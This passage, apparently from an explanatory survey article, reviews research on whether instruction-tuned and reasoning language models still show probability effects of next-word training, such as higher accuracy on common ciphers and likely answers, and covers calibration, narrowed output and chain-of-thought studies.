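# Whether reasoning models and instruction-tuned assistants still show the probability effects of next-word training

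## What are probability effects, and why does next-word training predict them?

A large language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next in a text. A chatbot writes its reply by using these probabilities to choose one token after another. Developers train the network mainly by having it predict the next token of Internet text, which is called next-word prediction or autoregression. People then use the model for tasks that have little to do with predicting web pages, such as sorting lists, doing arithmetic and decoding messages.

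A probability effect is a difference in a model's accuracy or effort that depends on how likely the answer is as text, or how common the task is in the training data, when the steps required are the same. Many models show these effects even on tasks with exactly one right answer and a fixed procedure for reaching it, where how common the answer is in English should make no difference. In *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, decoded a simple cipher correctly 51% of the time when the message was an ordinary sentence and 13% of the time when it was an unlikely string of words.

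Current models receive a good deal of training beyond next-word prediction. Whether that training removes the effects depends partly on what each stage rewards.

### The stages of training

Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training. The network starts with random parameters, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into a prediction. It predicts the next token at each position in a passage, and the training procedure adjusts the parameters to give a higher probability to the token that appeared in the text. Because internet text is varied, the network is also trained on other tasks. For example, predicting what follows "17 + 34 =" trains it in arithmetic. The result is a base model, which continues text well but needs careful prompting to do what a user asks.

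All training after pretraining is called post-training, and it often begins with instruction tuning. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI had contractors write good responses to requests, then trained its base model, GPT-3, on about 13,000 prompts paired with such responses. The model is still trained to predict the next word, but on requests with good responses instead of web pages.

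Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) also changes the form of the training objective. The model now writes its own responses, and training makes each response more or less probable according to a reward. Ouyang and colleagues had contractors rank several responses to the same request, then trained a second network to predict those rankings and used its predictions as the reward. Training on preferences alone reduced the model's accuracy on some standard language tests, so they mixed in updates from the older objective, which raised the probability of pretraining text.

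Reinforcement learning on checkable answers replaces the predicted preference with an automatic check. In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek-AI (2025) had a base model write 16 attempts at each question. A rule compared final answers in mathematics with the known ones, and test cases checked computer code. Training then made the attempts that scored above their group's average more probable. The reward depended on the answer and the layout, not on the content of the reasoning. A model trained this way, or on the outputs of such a model, is called a reasoning model. It writes a long chain of thought, called a reasoning trace, before it answers.

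Real pipelines separate these stages less cleanly. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage of training for an open family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. Pretraining ran on up to 5.9 trillion tokens. A further 100 billion tokens of "midtraining" deliberately included instructions and reasoning traces, so even the base model had already been trained on both.

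The argument below assumes that next-word prediction makes up most of a model's training, which is true of Olmo 3. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) reports about 1.12 million hours of processor time for the larger model's shared base, including a first round of tuning on reasoning traces, and about 97,000 for the reasoning version's further post-training. The gap is much wider in tokens, with 5.5 trillion in pretraining, nearly 300 times the roughly 18.7 billion covered by the reinforcement learning updates. However, this is only one family of models, and most developers publish no such breakdown. The share of reinforcement learning is also growing, since the reasoning version's post-training used 17 times as much energy as the instruction-tuned version's. Finally, the share of computing time spent on each kind of training is only a rough guide to how much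 it influences behavior.

### The shift cipher and three kinds of probability

A shift cipher moves each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of 13, known as rot-13, "time" becomes "gvzr"; with a shift of 12, rot-12, it becomes "fuyq". Decoding either one means shifting the letters back, so rot-12 is no harder than rot-13. But McCoy and colleagues estimate that rot-13 is over 100 times more common in Internet text than rot-12. It is more common because members of online puzzle forums use it to post hints that nobody will read by accident.

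That contrast is one of task frequency: how often the training text illustrates a task, or a particular variant of it.

Output probability is how likely the correct answer is as a piece of text, regardless of the question. For example, "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" has a high output probability and "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" has a very low one, though decoding either from rot-13 takes the same letter-by-letter procedure.

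Input probability is the corresponding measure for the text the model receives. An English sentence is the input when a model encodes a message and the output when it decodes one, so experimenters can use one set of sentences to test the effects of both input and output probability.

These quantities are estimates, since the training text of most commercial models is secret. McCoy and colleagues counted mentions of each cipher in C4, a public collection of web pages, and used GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, to estimate the probability of sentences. A commercial model's probabilities will differ somewhat, but hardly enough to make the "jungle of dogs" example probable.

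### Predicting behavior from the training problem

McCoy and colleagues predicted these effects in advance, using what they call a teleological approach. They identify the problem a system developed to solve and infer from it how the system is likely to behave. Biologists also use this method. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023), the fuller preprint of the same study, gives the example of Clark's nutcracker, a bird that buries thousands of seeds a year and digs them up months later. It should therefore have an excellent memory for places, and in tests it does better than the scrub jay, a relative that depends much less on buried food.

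The approach is most useful when a system does a job other than the one that shaped it. For example, biologists trace some human back pain to walking on two legs with a mammalian body plan that evolved for four. A next-word predictor that decodes ciphers is also doing a job other than the one it was trained for.

For a language model, the problem has three parts: the training task (next-word prediction), the distribution of examples (Internet text) and the architecture (a neural network). Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, place this kind of analysis at the neuroscientist David Marr's "computational level", which concerns what problem a system solves, not how it solves it. They start there because researchers understand little of what goes on inside a large network but know exactly what its training objective is, since people wrote it.

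The method's proponents do not expect a model's goals to explain all of its properties. They also concede that a complete analysis would have to cover instruction tuning. They left it out because next-word prediction is the much longer phase of training, and they conjecture that this makes it more formative.

### The Bayesian argument

The derivation starts from the job that next-word training sets: given an input, find the most probable output. Bayes' rule rewrites that probability as

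P(output | input) = P(input | output) × P(output) / P(input)

The denominator, P(input), is the same for every candidate output, so it doesn't affect which one ranks highest. Maximizing P(output | input) therefore means maximizing P(input | output) × P(output). The first factor, the likelihood, is how probable the input would be if the output were the right one. The second, the prior, is how probable the output is as text, regardless of the input.

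In ordinary writing, many continuations are possible, and the prior properly helps choose among them. But in a deterministic task, the likelihood alone determines the answer. If the input is "gvzr" and the cipher is rot-13, the likelihood is above zero for "time" and exactly zero for every other word. Zero times any prior is still zero, so it should not matter whether the answer is a common word or a rare one.

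But a network learns the likelihood from examples and only approximates it, so some wrong candidates will have a small likelihood instead of zero. When more than one candidate has a likelihood above zero, the prior again affects how they rank, and a common wrong answer can score higher than a rare right one.

An invented example illustrates the size of this effect. Suppose the right answer is a rare word, and its only rival is a near-miss that is 200 times more likely as text. A network that has learned the cipher fairly well gives the right word a likelihood of 0.95 and the near-miss 0.01. A second version that has learned the cipher better gives the near-miss only 0.0001.

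| Invented case | Candidate | Likelihood | Relative prior | Product | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair skill | Right word | 0.95 | 1 | 0.95 | 32% |
| Fair skill | Near-miss | 0.01 | 200 | 2.00 | 68% |
| Better skill | Right word | 0.95 | 1 | 0.95 | 98% |
| Better skill | Near-miss | 0.0001 | 200 | 0.02 | 2% |

With fair skill, the likelihood favors the right word by 95 to 1, but the prior favors the near-miss by 200 to 1, so the near-miss is more probable overall. A program that always printed the most probable candidate would get this item wrong every time, and one that sampled in proportion to the probabilities would get it wrong about two times in three. With better skill, the likelihood favors the right word by 9,500 to 1, and the error nearly disappears.

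The prior is the same in both versions, so better skill at the task shrank the effect without changing its cause. The effect would return on a hard enough item. If a rival answer were 20,000 times more likely as text than the correct one, the better network would again be wrong 68% of the time. High accuracy on a test therefore doesn't show that the prior has weakened.

Task frequency affects the output through the likelihood. A network that has seen few examples of rot-12 has had little chance to learn which ciphertext goes with which message, so its likelihoods are noisier and the prior has more influence. When the network can barely do the task, the likelihood is nearly flat and the output is close to a sample from the prior. McCoy and colleagues connect this with GPT-4's errors on ciphers it could not decode, where it sometimes produced famous quotations such as "To be or not to be".

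Input probability should matter less. It can work in a similar way to task frequency, because the enciphered form of "time" will have appeared in a network's training more often than that of "emit", and the network may handle it better. But neural networks usually cope well with new inputs that resemble old ones, and less well with new tasks, so a rare input need not be a problem. McCoy and colleagues identify an exception for tasks whose answer cannot be worked out from the input. For example, a model can give a public figure's birthday only if that person appeared in its training data, so the probability of the input matters a great deal. Output probability has the broadest effect of the three, since it influences the answer whenever the network is at all uncertain, and networks are rarely completely certain.

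This argument doesn't require a network to contain a likelihood and a prior as separate parts, and McCoy and colleagues say in the preprint that they aren't claiming networks do. They argue that the problem has this structure, so behavior that fits the training should reflect it, however the network produces that behavior. Ku and colleagues add that a Bayesian model can be useful even for a system that only roughly approximates Bayesian inference, because the system's departures from the ideal show what still needs explaining.

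### Signs of the prior inside a model

Zhang, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Mitigating the Influence of the Prior Distribution*, provide some more direct evidence about the mechanism. They gave a small instruction-tuned model, Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, the word "jogjefm", in a cipher that shifts each letter forward by one, and asked it to decode one letter at a time. The model correctly wrote out i, n, f, i, d, e, l, but then gave its answer as "infield" instead of "infidel". The error occurred at the last step, when the model turned the letters into a word.

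They then tried two remedies. First, they added a line to the prompt telling the model not to rely on its prior knowledge. The line gave no information about how to do the task, yet it raised accuracy at forming acronyms from 13% to 46% and at counting letters from 12% to 49%. It barely helped with the cipher. Second, they lightly trained the model further on a few thousand examples, none of which shared an answer with the test. Cipher accuracy rose from 31.9% to about 99%. In counting, the original model had done well on round numbers and failed on most others. After the training, its accuracy fell as the list got longer, as one would expect if length were the real difficulty.

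Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model already had the information it needed and that the prior was steering it away from the right answer. Their conclusion is supported by the much smaller gains on two tasks where every correct answer is so rare that the prior gives little advantage to any of them. Accuracy alone cannot fully separate a weaker prior from a sharper likelihood, though, and training on a task could easily produce some of each. The experiment does show that a very small amount of targeted training can nearly eliminate errors on a task where a probability effect had been large. This is a reason to be cautious about assuming that the longest phase of training must dominate.

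### What the argument does not claim

McCoy and colleagues predict that X is harder than Y for language models, not that models cannot do X. A model that decodes rot-12 perfectly with one prompting method therefore does not refute them, as long as in other settings it makes errors, and makes more of them on rot-12 than on rot-13. Because their predictions are comparative, they also saw no need to find the best possible prompt, only to treat the two conditions being compared alike.

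A claim this modest is hard to refute with a model that gets everything right, because a defender can always say the test was too easy. The claim has content only if someone can name harder tests on which the difference should reappear, and then run them.

They also don't claim that next-word prediction is the only possible source of the effects. Any system that models the distribution of text would probably be sensitive to how likely a string is, and any system that learns statistically would probably do better on tasks it has practiced more. So a different training objective could produce its own probability effects.

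### Two expectations for models with further training

In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) ask what should happen when developers train a base model to reason. They consider o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, and set out two opposing expectations.

One possibility is that the effects should fade. Unlike next-word training, reinforcement learning on checkable answers rewards the model for being right, so a likely-sounding wrong answer gets no more reward than an absurd one. In the terms of the worked example, this training should sharpen the likelihood and might also teach the model to discount the prior.

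The other is that the effects should persist. OpenAI has not published the details of o1's training, but it very probably included a lot of next-word prediction, and the model still produces both its reasoning and its answer one probable token at a time. If the parameters still encode the prior from pretraining, reasoning models should make fewer errors overall, but those errors should still fall mostly on rare tasks and unlikely answers.

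## Do instruction-tuned assistants show probability effects?

McCoy and colleagues found clear probability effects in GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 3, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.0, assistants from 2023 and 2024 that had all gone through instruction tuning or similar training. They had predicted these effects from next-word training alone, but the effects still appeared after tuning. The study didn't compare any assistant with its own base model, so it can't show whether tuning made the effects weaker or stronger.

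All five models are several generations old, so their scores are history and say little about how accurate a current assistant would be.

### How the experiments worked

The study used 11 tasks. Models sorted lists, counted items, reversed the order of words, formed acronyms, multiplied three-digit numbers and applied a linear function. They also moved each "a", "an" or "the" in front of the word before it, used three kinds of code (shift ciphers, a keyboard cipher and Pig Latin) and gave the birthdays of public figures. For every task except the birthdays, a simple procedure produces the answer from the input. McCoy and colleagues chose tasks on which the models would make mistakes, so that any difference between conditions could be seen.

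They used plain prompts and set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses each token, to 0, so each model always wrote its most probable next token. Most conditions had 100 items, but the acronym task had 1,000.

McCoy and colleagues varied output probability by altering sentences from Global Voices, a news service. They used the language model RoBERTa to replace some words with unlikely but grammatical ones, which gave medium-probability sentences. Shuffling all but the first and last words of these sentences gave the low-probability set. They scored the probabilities with GPT-2. Because of the shuffling, the low-probability answers are ungrammatical as well as unlikely, but the steps for decoding or reversing them are the same as for the other sentences.

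To test the effect of task frequency, they paired common tasks with rare ones of equal complexity. For several pairs, they also counted examples in web text. Alphabetical sorting, for instance, is about 150 times as common as sorting in reverse. Another pair compared the function (9/5)x + 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit and is common on the web, with (7/5)x + 31, which has no special use. The statistical tests generally controlled for input and output length and for the probabilities that weren't under study.

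McCoy and colleagues found in a spelling test that the models could reliably spell out their tokens. This addresses the objection that ciphers and acronyms might be unfair tests because the models process tokens, which often cover several letters.

### What the assistants got wrong

GPT-4's results include some of the largest differences.

| GPT-4's task | What varied | Likely or common | Unlikely or rare |
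|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding rot-13 | Output probability | 51% | 13% |
| Reversing a list of words | Output probability | 97% | 53% |
| Swapping articles | Output probability | 83% | 2% |
| Writing Pig Latin | Task frequency | 42% | 23% |
| Encoding into rot-13 | Input probability | 21% | 11% |

Output probability had a statistically significant effect in all but two combinations of model and task. The exceptions were Claude 3 on acronyms and Gemini 1.0 on shift ciphers, where Gemini scored 0% throughout and so could not do worse.

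The models' wrong answers were often more likely text than the correct answers. McCoy and colleagues took ordinary sentences, changed one word to an unlikely but grammatical one, and enciphered the result. One message read "Because of this, their names were chanted for security reasons," and GPT-4 decoded "chanted" as "changed". On items like this, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 produced the more likely sentence more often than the correct one. This is better evidence of a bias toward likely text than a drop in accuracy would be, because a model that only had trouble decoding unusual sentences could have made any kind of mistake.

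Counting gave a similar result. Accuracy often jumped at multiples of 10, which people write more often than neighboring numbers. GPT-4's accuracy had a correlation of 0.84 with how often a number appears in text and 0.70 with the number's size. Longer lists are harder to count, so size should have been the better predictor.

The clearest task-frequency result came from testing every shift cipher from 1 to 25. The three most common shifts in web text are 1, the simplest example; 3, which Julius Caesar used; and 13. GPT-4 decoded at least 50% of messages at each of these shifts and less than 3% at each of the other 22. Claude 3 also did well on some of the rare shifts, so it may have had a more general method, but its accuracy still peaked at 13.

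Even a one-letter change to a task could affect accuracy. Versions of Pig Latin differ in the syllable they add to words that start with a vowel, so "and" becomes "andway", "anday", "andyay" or "andhay". McCoy and colleagues found 68, 46, 26 and 8 examples of these endings, respectively, in the Pile, a large public collection of text, and none of a fifth ending, "say". When models translated English into Pig Latin, they tended to be more accurate with the more common endings. The effect was weaker when they translated back into English, perhaps because removing an unfamiliar ending is easier than producing one.

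Input probability mattered much less, as McCoy and colleagues had predicted, and had little or no effect on most tasks. But all five models were far better at giving the birthdays of people whose names were more likely as text. Every birthday in the test was on Wikipedia, so a system that looked up the answers would have gotten them all right.

GPT-4's smaller effect on rot-13 encoding is harder to explain, since the answer can be worked out from the input. In the preprint, McCoy and colleagues conjecture that GPT-4 had partly memorized the enciphered forms of particular words instead of learning the rule. If so, encoding a message depended partly on recall, as giving a person's birthday does.

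In the preprint, GPT-4 applied the Celsius function more accurately when the prompt mentioned temperature, which fits the idea that the model had learned the function in that context. But accuracy also rose when the added sentence said only that the task was to return an answer based on an input. Some differences in accuracy between prompts therefore have no obvious connection to how common a task is, so the prompts being compared need to be worded as similarly as possible.

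GPT-4 was more accurate than GPT-3.5 on almost every task, but it showed the same probability effects. So did models given several worked examples in the prompt.

### Few direct comparisons of base and tuned models

Measuring what tuning does to these effects requires testing a base model and a tuned version of it on the same items. As of December 2026, there appears to be no published comparison of this kind that varies output probability or task frequency on deterministic tasks like those McCoy and colleagues used.

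One early obstacle was that open models were too weak. McCoy and colleagues ran preliminary tests on OLMo and Llama 2, whose base versions are public, but these small models scored 0% on most tasks. Open models have improved a great deal since, so weakness is probably no longer the main obstacle.

The nearest comparison is in an appendix to *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026). It tests base and tuned versions of Alibaba's Qwen-3 models, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on two small grammatical choices. In one task, the model had to write "a" or "an", depending on the word that would follow. Both versions did about equally well when the answer was "a". When it was "an", the rarer article, the tuned models made slightly more errors than the base models from 1.7 billion parameters upward.

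Tuning helped on the other task, where the model had to choose "is" or "are" to agree with a number it needed to work out. Base and tuned models both learned to write "are" where it belonged, but only tuned ones learned to write "is" reliably. The base models could do the arithmetic, since they gave the right number even after the wrong verb. *Latent Planning* attributes the difference to the training data, because choosing an article resembles pretraining text while arithmetic is a focus of instruction tuning. If that is right, tuning reduces a lean toward one answer on the kinds of task it covers and may slightly increase it elsewhere. Two tasks in one model family can't establish this, and neither was designed to test probability effects.

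Bigoulaeva, Tayyar Madabushi and Gurevych (2025), in *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs*, instruction-tuned 90 models, mostly based on Llama 2, and compared them with base models that had worked examples in the prompt. The tuned models tended to do well on the same tasks as their base models, though the tasks in the tuning data also made a difference. Bigoulaeva and colleagues conclude that pretraining data still limits what a tuned model can do. That is plausible, but some tasks are harder than others, which would make the tuned and base models' scores correlate even if task frequency had no effect.

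Some evidence also suggests that tuned models depend on familiar forms of a problem. In *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (2026), Munjal, Christophe and colleagues report that tuned models lost a lot of accuracy on altered versions of standard math problems. Without worked examples in the prompt, base models outscored their tuned versions on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. However, altering a problem can make it harder as well as rarer, and the base models' advantage disappeared when the prompt included examples.

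Grammar allows a more direct measure of frequency, although grammatical choices have no single right answer. *Instruction-Tuned Models Locally Produce More Syntactic Overlap* (2026) measured how much a model's reply reused grammatical rules from the previous turn of a conversation. Tuned models' replies overlapped more than base models' did, and the increase was greater for common rules than for rare ones. This suggests that tuning can shift a model's writing toward common constructions.

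Izzo (2026), in *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions*, compared the next-token probabilities of Pythia, a family of open base models, with the frequencies in its training text. The two were almost identical for about 20% of the contexts sampled, and agreement generally improved with model size. Izzo tested no tuned models, so there is no matching figure for how far tuning moves a model from those frequencies.

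### Calibration

Much more research compares the calibration of base and tuned models. A model is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right. For example, about 70% of the answers to which it assigns a 70% probability should be correct.

The best-known early case is OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which later papers cite for the finding that the pretrained model was well calibrated and that post-training worsened its calibration. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) still describes worse calibration as the usual result of instruction tuning and RLHF, even when accuracy improves.

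*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compares six pairs of base and tuned models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. On average, tuning raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points but widened the gap between the models' probabilities and their accuracy by 13.1 points. The 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 changed the most, with accuracy rising from 49% to 57% and the gap growing from 6 points to 38.

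Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also separated the effect of tuning from that of the chat format. Adding the format widened the gap by another 2.7 points, so most of the increase came from the tuning. In another test, they showed the models an answer and asked how likely it was to be correct. The models gave higher confidence when the answer appeared as their own reply than when it appeared in the user's message.

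One explanation is that next-word training pushes a model to match its probabilities to how often it is right, while training on a reward does not. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) starts from the loss used in next-word prediction, which penalizes a model for giving a low probability to the text that actually follows. Suppose a model gives its top answers a 70% probability but is right only 60% of the time. Lowering those probabilities would reduce the loss, and a long pretraining run should find such an easy improvement.

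In more than 650 experiments on open-ended questions, Nakkiran and colleagues tested whether models' confidence matched their accuracy. They sampled 50 responses to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, and compared the largest group's share of the responses with how often its answer was right. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, but many tuned models were overconfident.

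They also compared three stages of one model, Mistral 7B. The base model and a version with supervised instruction tuning, which still uses the next-word loss, were fairly well calibrated. A version trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward network, was much worse calibrated.

Supervised tuning can harm calibration. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) found overconfidence on MMLU in several open models after supervised tuning alone. The next-word loss favors good calibration only on text like the training examples, and a few thousand instruction responses may differ a lot from a multiple-choice exam.

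Poor calibration is different from a probability effect. An overconfident model gives too much probability to its first choice, whether that choice is a common word or a rare one. At temperature 0, which McCoy and colleagues used, making the first choice more probable doesn't change the answer.

Wagner and Abend (2026), in *Express Your Doubts*, argue that training can even reward overconfidence. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, a model that estimates the distribution should give heads a probability of 60%, but a model rewarded for each correct guess should always say heads. Likewise, an ideal assistant decoding a cipher would put all its probability on the one correct message. Calibration results therefore show that tuning substantially changes a model's probabilities, but not whether the change favors likely text.

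### Narrower output

Tuned models also give less varied responses than base models, a pattern researchers call mode collapse. This is closer to a probability effect, since the remaining responses are often the most conventional.

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked models to make random choices. GPT-4o, an OpenAI assistant, picked 42 in 78% of attempts when asked for a random number from 1 to 100, and heads in 85% of coin flips. When asked to choose between two options with probabilities of 70% and 30%, GPT-4o chose the 70% option in all 200 attempts.

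They then compared base and tuned versions of three open models on five target distributions. They measured error by total variation distance, which is 0 when the model's choices match the target and 1 when the two don't overlap at all. The average error rose from 0.19 in the base version to 0.34 in the tuned version of Llama 3.1, from 0.20 to 0.45 in Mistral, and from 0.20 to 0.54 in Qwen2.5.

In OLMo 2, an earlier model in the same family as Olmo 3, the error rose with each stage of training, from 0.236 in the base model to 0.321 after supervised tuning, 0.411 after DPO and 0.442 after reinforcement learning on checkable answers. More training was not enough by itself to cause the problem. A version of Qwen2.5 pretrained on trillions more tokens, mostly code, did no worse than the original base model.

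These results are about the closest we have to a controlled experiment on tuning, but they don't show models simply favoring common text. When Jang and colleagues told GPT-4o not to pick 42, it mostly picked 37. The most common picks in five other model families were 73, 47, 53, 42 and 1. If tuning simply amplified the frequencies of numbers on the web, the families' picks should be more alike.

Some of the outputs an assistant favors come from post-training. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) describes how Hamilton and Mimno traced a stock story about a character called Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in the post-training data of one open model. Text that is unlikely according to GPT-2 or a count of web pages may therefore be very likely for a particular assistant, which complicates measuring probability effects.

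Other evidence suggests that pretraining frequencies survive tuning. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) asked assistants to name a US state, and they repeatedly answered California or Texas. When the researchers asked Claude 4 Sonnet for a range of states with a probability for each, the probabilities were close to how often each state appears in a public pretraining dataset. Jang and colleagues likewise found that GPT-4o could describe a target distribution almost perfectly but failed to sample from it. Tuning seems to change which parts of the learned distribution reach the output more than it erases the distribution.

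### Do human raters prefer likely text?

Zhang and colleagues propose that part of the narrowing comes from the people who rate responses. Psychologists have found that people tend to like what is familiar and to judge statements that are easy to read as more truthful. If raters favor typical text for these reasons, a model trained on their preferences will learn to produce more of it.

One study tested whether people prefer likelier text using HelpSteer, a public dataset in which people rated responses for correctness and overall helpfulness. It selected 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with the same correctness rating, then measured how likely each response was under a base model. Raters tended to find the likelier response more helpful. The estimated weight they gave to likelihood, which would be 0 if it didn't affect their ratings, was 0.57 with one base model's probabilities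 and 0.65 with another's.

The pairs had equal ratings for correctness, but not for clarity or organization. Likely text may also be easier to follow, which would give raters a good reason to prefer it. Either way, the reward rises with how likely the text is, so the raters' reason makes little difference to the trained model.

This could strengthen a pull toward likely text. Suppose the base model makes one response three times as probable as another, and both are equally good. RLHF usually includes a penalty for moving away from the base model, so if raters cared only about quality, the ratio would stay at three to one. A preference for typical text in effect raises the base model's probabilities to a power greater than one. With a power of two, the ratio becomes nine to one.

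On a task with a right answer, rewarding correctness works against this effect. The invented example below has one right answer and one wrong one, and the base model gives the likelier text three times the probability of the other. Rewarding correctness multiplies the odds of the right answer by 20. The percentages show the chance that a model sampling from its probabilities gives the right answer.

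| Invented case | Right answer is the likelier text | Right answer is the less likely text |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 75% | 25% |
| Tuned, raters reward only correctness | 98% | 87% |
| Tuned, raters also reward typical text | 99% | 69% |

Both kinds of tuning make the model more accurate and reduce the probability effect, which is the difference between the columns. The effect falls from 50 points in the base model to about 11 when raters care only about correctness, and to about 30 when they also favor typical text. If the reward for correctness were weaker or the preference for typical text stronger, tuning could make the effect larger than in the base model.

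The penalty for diverging from the base model may bias the tuned model even if raters have no such preference. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) shows mathematically that this penalty can pass on the base model's biases, and that in some cases a minority preference can disappear completely.

But raters can't fully explain the narrower output. Zhang and colleagues also measured the variety of poems at different stages of Tulu 3, an open model built on Llama 3.1. The score fell from 45.4% for the base model to 20.8% after supervised tuning and 10.8% after DPO, so more than two-thirds of the loss came before any training on preferences. Jang and colleagues also found a large increase in error in Mistral, whose developers describe its tuning as supervised only. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that supervised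 tuning can make output either more or less varied, depending on the model and data.

On a deterministic task, raters' preference for typical text probably matters more when they don't check the answer. A rater comparing two decodings of an enciphered message without working through the letters would probably prefer "their names were changed" to the correct "their names were chanted", and so reward the mistake. Working through the letters would lead the rater to reward the correct answer, however odd it looked.

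## Does writing out the reasoning remove the effects?

Writing out the steps made the assistants of 2023 and 2024 far better at rare tasks, but their accuracy still depended on how common the task was and how likely the answer was. *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy, 2024) tested GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3.1 on shift ciphers using chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write intermediate steps before its answer. These models were ordinary assistants, so the study falls between the tests without written steps and those on reasoning models such as o1.

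### How the experiment worked

Each item was a single word encoded with a shift cipher, using shifts from 1 to 25. All the words had seven letters and two tokens in GPT-4's vocabulary, so differences in length or tokenization could not explain the results. Prabhakar and colleagues ranked the words by their probability under GPT-2 and formed five groups of 150, from very likely to very unlikely.

They chose shift ciphers because the easiest shift, 1, is not the most common one, 13.

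They wrote four prompts, each with one worked example:

- The standard prompt described the cipher and gave a decoded message with no steps.
- The letter-by-letter prompt showed one line per letter. For "fgnl" in rot-13, f becomes s, g becomes t, n becomes a and l becomes y, so the word is "stay".
- The arithmetic prompt turned each letter into a number from 0 to 25, subtracted the shift, wrapped around the alphabet if necessary and turned the result back into a letter. It included a table of letter positions.
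- The number prompt used the same arithmetic on sequences of numbers, with no letters at all.

With the standard prompt, GPT-4 scored zero at most shifts. Letter-by-letter reasoning raised its average to 32%. GPT-4 was nearly perfect on the number version, and most of its few errors came from answers that ran out of space.

GPT-4 could therefore do the arithmetic and keep track of a procedure with several steps. If writing out the steps had made it follow the rule exactly, it should have decoded the letters nearly perfectly too. But the number version removed two possible sources of error, since GPT-4 no longer had to know the alphabet and no likely English word could bias its answer. The arithmetic prompt, which supplied the alphabet but still asked for a word, gave better results than the letter-by-letter prompt but much worse results than the number version.

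Claude 3 Opus and the largest Llama 3.1 model showed similar trends. Llama 3.1 wrote out steps even with the standard prompt, which Prabhakar and colleagues attribute to chains of thought in its training data.

### Four patterns of accuracy

Prabhakar and colleagues described four ways a model might decode a message. Each would produce a different pattern on a plot of accuracy against shift.

| Type of processing | Expected pattern |
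|---|---|
| Symbolic: applies the rule exactly | 100% at every shift |
| Noisy: applies the rule, but any step can go wrong | Accuracy falls as the number of steps rises |
| Memorized: recalls familiar cases | High accuracy at common shifts, especially 13, and low accuracy elsewhere |
| Probabilistic: favors likely answers | Likely words do better than unlikely ones |

The "steps" in noisy processing are the places a model has to count along the alphabet within each line of its written reasoning. A small chance of error at each step adds up quickly. If a model had a 1% chance of error at each step, it would decode all seven letters correctly 93% of the time with a shift of 1, but only 43% of the time with a shift of 12.

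A model can also count in either direction. Moving back 25 places gives the same letter as moving forward one, so a shift of 25 can be as easy as a shift of 1. The number of places to count is then the smaller of the shift and 26 minus the shift, which is highest at 13. If noise were the only factor, rot-13 should therefore be the hardest shift cipher.

GPT-4's results combined three of the patterns. Accuracy fell as the shift rose from 1 to 12 and recovered at the highest shifts, as two-way noisy processing predicts. Accuracy was also much higher for likely words than for unlikely ones. Finally, accuracy peaked sharply at a shift of 13, where noise predicts it should be lowest. Memorization can explain this peak, but difficulty can't. The peak also appeared with the arithmetic prompt.

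Rot-13's symmetry weakens this inference somewhat. Moving a letter forward 13 places gives the same result as moving it back 13, so GPT-4 could confuse the two directions and still get the right answer. It sometimes made this mistake at other shifts. With a shift of 20, for example, it often moved letters back 6 places, which is the same as forward 20, instead of back 20. Part of the peak could therefore come from this symmetry and not from practice. But the symmetry can't fully explain GPT-4's success with rot-13, since without written steps the model had also done well at the other two common shifts, 1 and 3.

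Prabhakar and colleagues then fitted a logistic regression, a statistical model that estimates how several factors change the odds of a correct answer. It had five predictors:

- the log probability of the enciphered input
- the log probability of the correct output
- how often the shift appears in web text
- the shift itself
- the smaller of the shift and 26 minus the shift

Every predictor in the regression except input probability had a significant effect, with p-values below 10⁻¹⁵. The regression reproduced the main trends in GPT-4's accuracy but not the exact curve. Chance is an unlikely explanation for p-values this small, but with thousands of items, even a modest effect can produce them. The evidence on frequency comes from only 25 shifts. Of the three common ones, 1 and 3 are also easy, so the case for memorization depends heavily on the shift of 13.

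### Where probability can enter a chain of thought

In rot-13, the message "fgnm" decodes to "staz", which is not an English word. Probability can affect the result at three points.

The first is writing each letter. After writing s, t and a, the model has to move m by 13 places to reach z. If its count is uncertain, y is one place off and more probable after the letters so far, because it would complete "stay".

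Even if the model writes z, it still has to join the letters into a word. It may write "stay" anyway, because "stay" is much more likely to appear in text. The small Llama 3 model that turned "infidel" into "infield" made this kind of error.

Finally, if the training data included many enciphered words, the model might recall one answer directly from the ciphertext while its written steps lead to another. Probability could then also influence the output by favoring the more likely answer.

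Prabhakar and colleagues compared the letters GPT-4 wrote in its reasoning with its final answers for 100 likely and 100 unlikely words in each of two ciphers. The table gives the number of words out of 100.

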